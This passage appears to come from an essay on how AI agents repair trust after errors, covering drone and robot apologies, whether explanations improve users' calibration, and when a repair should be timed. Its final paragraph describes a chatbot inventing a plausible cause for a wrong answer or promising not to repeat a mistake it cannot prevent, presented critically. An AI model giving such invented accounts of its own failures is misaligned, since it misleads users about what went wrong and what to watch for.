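The apology does some good here because the user had become too cautious about a fairly reliable drone. If the drone were right in only 40 of 100 rooms, the same apology would lead the user to accept 12 more correct pieces of advice and 18 more wrong ones. The explanation instead helps by showing the user which advice to doubt.

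Few of the explanations gave users that kind of help. Kox's robot came closest when it said that an enemy with an ally's weapon had confused it, because participants could watch for that situation. The drone blamed a faulty camera signal in its apology but didn't say that anyone had fixed the camera, and the guide's sensor was presumably still as weak after the explosion. Taken literally, both messages gave users reason to be wary of the next piece of advice. Yet civilians' trust in the drone recovered more after its apology than after silence, and ratings of the guide's ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0.

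People may have given the agents credit for being open about their faults, but this openness only suggests that an agent is honest, not that its sensor works. None of these experiments tested whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong after the agent tried to repair trust, so they can't show whether any of the explanations improved calibration.

The timing of a trust repair could also matter. Kox describes an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot's apology did not work when given immediately after the error, but did when given as people next had to decide whether to trust the robot. An explanation might also be most useful at that moment, since a warning about smoke, for example, is easier to act on at the door of a smoky room than several rooms earlier.

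An agent can give a useful explanation only if it has accurate information about why it failed. A delivery robot can check its battery log, but a language model's account of its own reasoning may be inaccurate. If a chatbot invents a plausible cause for a wrong answer, users will look out for the wrong problem. A chatbot that promises not to repeat a mistake may also be unable to keep that promise unless it can store the correction or its developer changes the model. In both cases, the chatbot misleads the user while trying to make up for a failure of ability, which resembles a failure of honesty.
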